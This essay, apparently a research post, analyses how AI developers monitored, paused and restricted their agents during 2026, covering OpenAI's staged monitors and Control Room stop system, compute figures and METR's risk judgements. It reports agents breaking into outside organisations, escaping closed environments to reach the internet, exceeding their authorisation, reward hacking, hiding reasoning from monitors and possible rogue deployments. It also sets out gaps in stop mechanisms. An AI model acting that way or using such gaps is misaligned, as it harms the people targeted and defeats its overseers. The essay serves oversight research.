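Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators see roughly what its internal risk teams see, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators could test the monitors with planted misbehaviour, which would be a better measure of how well the monitors work than the number of blocked actions.

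### How much compute goes to safety

In the sample week of 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research. If AI-driven research is part of AI research, it used at most about half of the total compute for AI research, since 12% of half is already 6%. Agents therefore seem to do a larger share of the safety work than of the other research.

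According to Business Today, Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. They are still only slightly above the 5% starting value in Gan's model of the race, though Gan may count compute differently. A single week is also a small sample, and this one included the days after the attack on Hugging Face, before OpenAI disclosed its role.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference the company monitors. For a researcher whose agents use $2,400 of inference a day, the median in October, monitoring would add $480. This is cheap compared with paying people to approve each action, but it uses enough compute to give a developer short of chips a reason to monitor less.

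### OpenAI's monitoring after July

The attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal agents and on the training of its most capable models, which it considered the most dangerous uses. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

OpenAI described a new system on 18 August. It works in stages:

1. Detectors examine the model's internal activity each time it produces a token.
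2. If they find something suspicious, AI investigators look at the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events. These investigators use more compute than the detectors.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern.
4. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

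The last rule matters because staff often can't tell at first whether an alarm is serious, as with the message board they found in June. That uncertainty is now a reason to stop. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all other work with tools.

In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The review is a sign that OpenAI is looking harder,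 but the number of organisations it told suggests that it had overlooked a good deal before.

### METR's judgement of the risk

A developer's agents may do little harm because they are monitored, or because they aren't capable of doing much. In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was low. METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's case, but did not think this created a significant risk, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

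A judgement that relies on agents' limited capabilities has to be made again for each new model. In 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This was not a prediction of catastrophe, and METR later agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But the agents' inability to organise themselves had become a much weaker reason for confidence, and OpenAI's agents did organise themselves in July.

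### What the companies stopped

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down the service that runs agents' code during training and paused the use of its most capable models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

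OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while researchers tested safeguards on smaller ones. The large run went ahead on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security.

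OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training reached the internet. At the end of that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI acknowledged the delay on 18 November and said it had needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards.

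| Start | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI's service for running agents' code in training | OpenAI restored it with tighter restrictions |
| Summer | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks, except for the largest planned run |
| 7 August | OpenAI's work on Astra outside high-security environments | Work resumed as teams moved it to secure environments |
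| Summer | Anthropic's external cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | The pause in training environments lasted several weeks |
| 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

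### The September pause

In the incident that led to the September pause, an agent found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but kept going. Staff were unsure whether to stop it and took about two and a half hours to do so by hand.

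That was far quicker than in July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own model. But most of the delay in September came after the monitor had detected the problem. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff took about five times as long as OpenAI's August rule allowed.

OpenAI then paused work with tools on its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents test its own defences, and some escaped their closed environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

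Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October, three weeks later. The pause had no visible lasting effect on how much researchers used agents, since the median researcher's daily use kept rising in October.

### A way to stop any job

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. Each job has to register with it and receives an identifier. Whenever the job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job is still authorised, and blocks the request if a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop.

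Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code. OpenAI chose this design because researchers write that code in many ways and change it often, while all their work depends on a few shared systems for running models. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which arises because the system briefly stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests.

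A copy that writes 50 tokens a second could produce 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds. In two and a half hours it could produce 450,000, within the range GPT-5 typically used for a software task that takes a person an hour. For every thousand copies running, the difference would be about 448 million tokens.

Control Room would be most useful against a model that OpenAI had already decided to stop. It does not speed up that decision, and the delay in deciding was the main problem in September. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's other software may keep running after the job loses access to the model, so a program an agent had already started could continue. A model that had copied itself to outside machines would not need authorisation.

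OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often the company has used it. Even so, the system weakens the version of premise 4 in which a developer wants to stop its agents and can't. One order should be enough to stop a job, as long as the agents depend on OpenAI's machines and have not taken over Control Room.

### Where Astra's compute went

A developer can also cut back one model without stopping everything. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its policy for rating dangerous abilities. It required researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. OpenAI's September report describes what happened to reinforcement learning compute over the following week.

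Compute for Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while compute for other models rose 17.2%. OpenAI says this increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These three numbers are enough to work out how the compute was divided. If A is what Astra-class models had before the restrictions and B is what the others had, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so B was about 2.9 times A. With the total before the restrictions set at 100:

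| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Use of Astra-class models fell by about 15 units, but total use fell by only about 2. Researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the chips, and the company concluded that compute under new restrictions "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

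The comparison starts from an unusual point because training had already fallen sharply after 20 July, and most of the compute for Astra-class models between then and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. The table therefore does not measure how much research OpenAI lost over the whole summer. It also covers only one week of one kind of work, and does not show whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

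These figures count against premise 4. If chips had to sit idle whenever a developer restricted a model, OpenAI would have lost about 15% of this compute. Because researchers could move to other models, it lost about 2%, plus whatever value they lost by using a weaker model. A developer can restrict a model on suspicion alone if it loses so little by doing so.

Pausing the newest model may do little to slow AI development, since most of the freed compute went straight back into training and experiments. Moving compute to other models is also only as safe as those models are. OpenAI trains its models in similar ways, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had joined the attack on Hugging Face alongside the newer research model. If the fault lay in the training methods, a developer could move chips from one misaligned model to another.

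### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after training resumed. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Because of these ratings, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

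The ratings measure what a model could do rather than what it is disposed to do, so a high rating does not mean that the model is misaligned. OpenAI may have fixed whatever made GPT-6.1 Astra exceed its authority. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mostly compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI also charges customers 20% less per token for the new model than for GPT-6 Astra. On one test of professional work, the new model did better at less than a third of the cost. Lower costs give customers a reason to run more copies. The autumn's safety work therefore delayed the supply of a more capable model by a month or two, after which supply grew again.

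### How much the pauses count for

People who doubt premise 4 can point out that OpenAI repeatedly stopped work while its rivals continued. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It went 11 days without using its best models in tool-based research, and it held back a product it could have sold. A company that always put speed first would not have done this. Anthropic, which had earlier dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, also stopped some work when its models caused trouble.

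The pauses did limited harm to OpenAI's business, however. Existing products stayed on sale, and with revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would have taken in about $1.5 billion during the September pause. Its two training pauses totaled 25 days, less than 5% of the 18 months that the race lasts in Gan's model. A developer might accept a delay of a few weeks but refuse the much longer delay of retraining a model from scratch.

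A more serious weakness is that developers may respond too late. OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble, but it shut down its training service only after agents had broken into another company and into its own research systems. A takeover attempt might leave no chance to respond afterwards. But OpenAI sometimes acted without waiting for harm. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, and in August it restricted Astra because of what the model might be able to do.

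The August restriction is probably the best evidence against premise 4. Most of the other stops came after somebody noticed misbehaviour, and a patient misaligned model would try to avoid misbehaviour that its developer could notice. A restriction based on ability would apply to that model too, unless it could hide its abilities in tests. OpenAI did not need to know Astra's aims to move it into a more secure environment. However, OpenAI released the model less than a month later, so this kind of restriction can be brief.

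In each case, the company itself decided when to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume. Inc. Russia reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that the leading companies agree in advance on a level of ability beyond which they would need further safety guarantees. The industry has no binding agreement of this kind so far, but one would make it harder for a company to lower its standard when a pause became expensive.

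### Employees who doubt that the models can be controlled

In late November, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders think the companies can fix the problems with their unreleased models, while others want them to stop training new ones. Insiders also disagree about whether to release future models to the public at all.

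The employees gave two main reasons for concern. Reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to earn its score by getting around the rules, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to do, and some internal models reportedly conceal their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* adds that staff found the systems difficult or impossible to control in some tests.

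If models conceal their reasoning, monitoring becomes less reliable just as developers depend on it more. OpenAI's detectors also examine a model's internal activity, which may be harder to fake than a written explanation. But one researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Outsiders can't check these claims, because the models are secret and the employees are unnamed. The two dozen employees are also a small fraction of the thousands at the two companies, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the employees had little to gain financially from voicing their concerns, and the companies did not simply dismiss them. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

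Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that several employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If they are right, the people who notice a problem may not be the ones who can order a stop. In September, even staff looking at an alert from a single run were unsure whether to end it. Deciding to withdraw a company's best model would be much harder and would involve more people with an interest in keeping it.

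An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that refused to sell a model but kept using it for research could still run thousands of copies, give them access to its code and use them to help train the model's successor.
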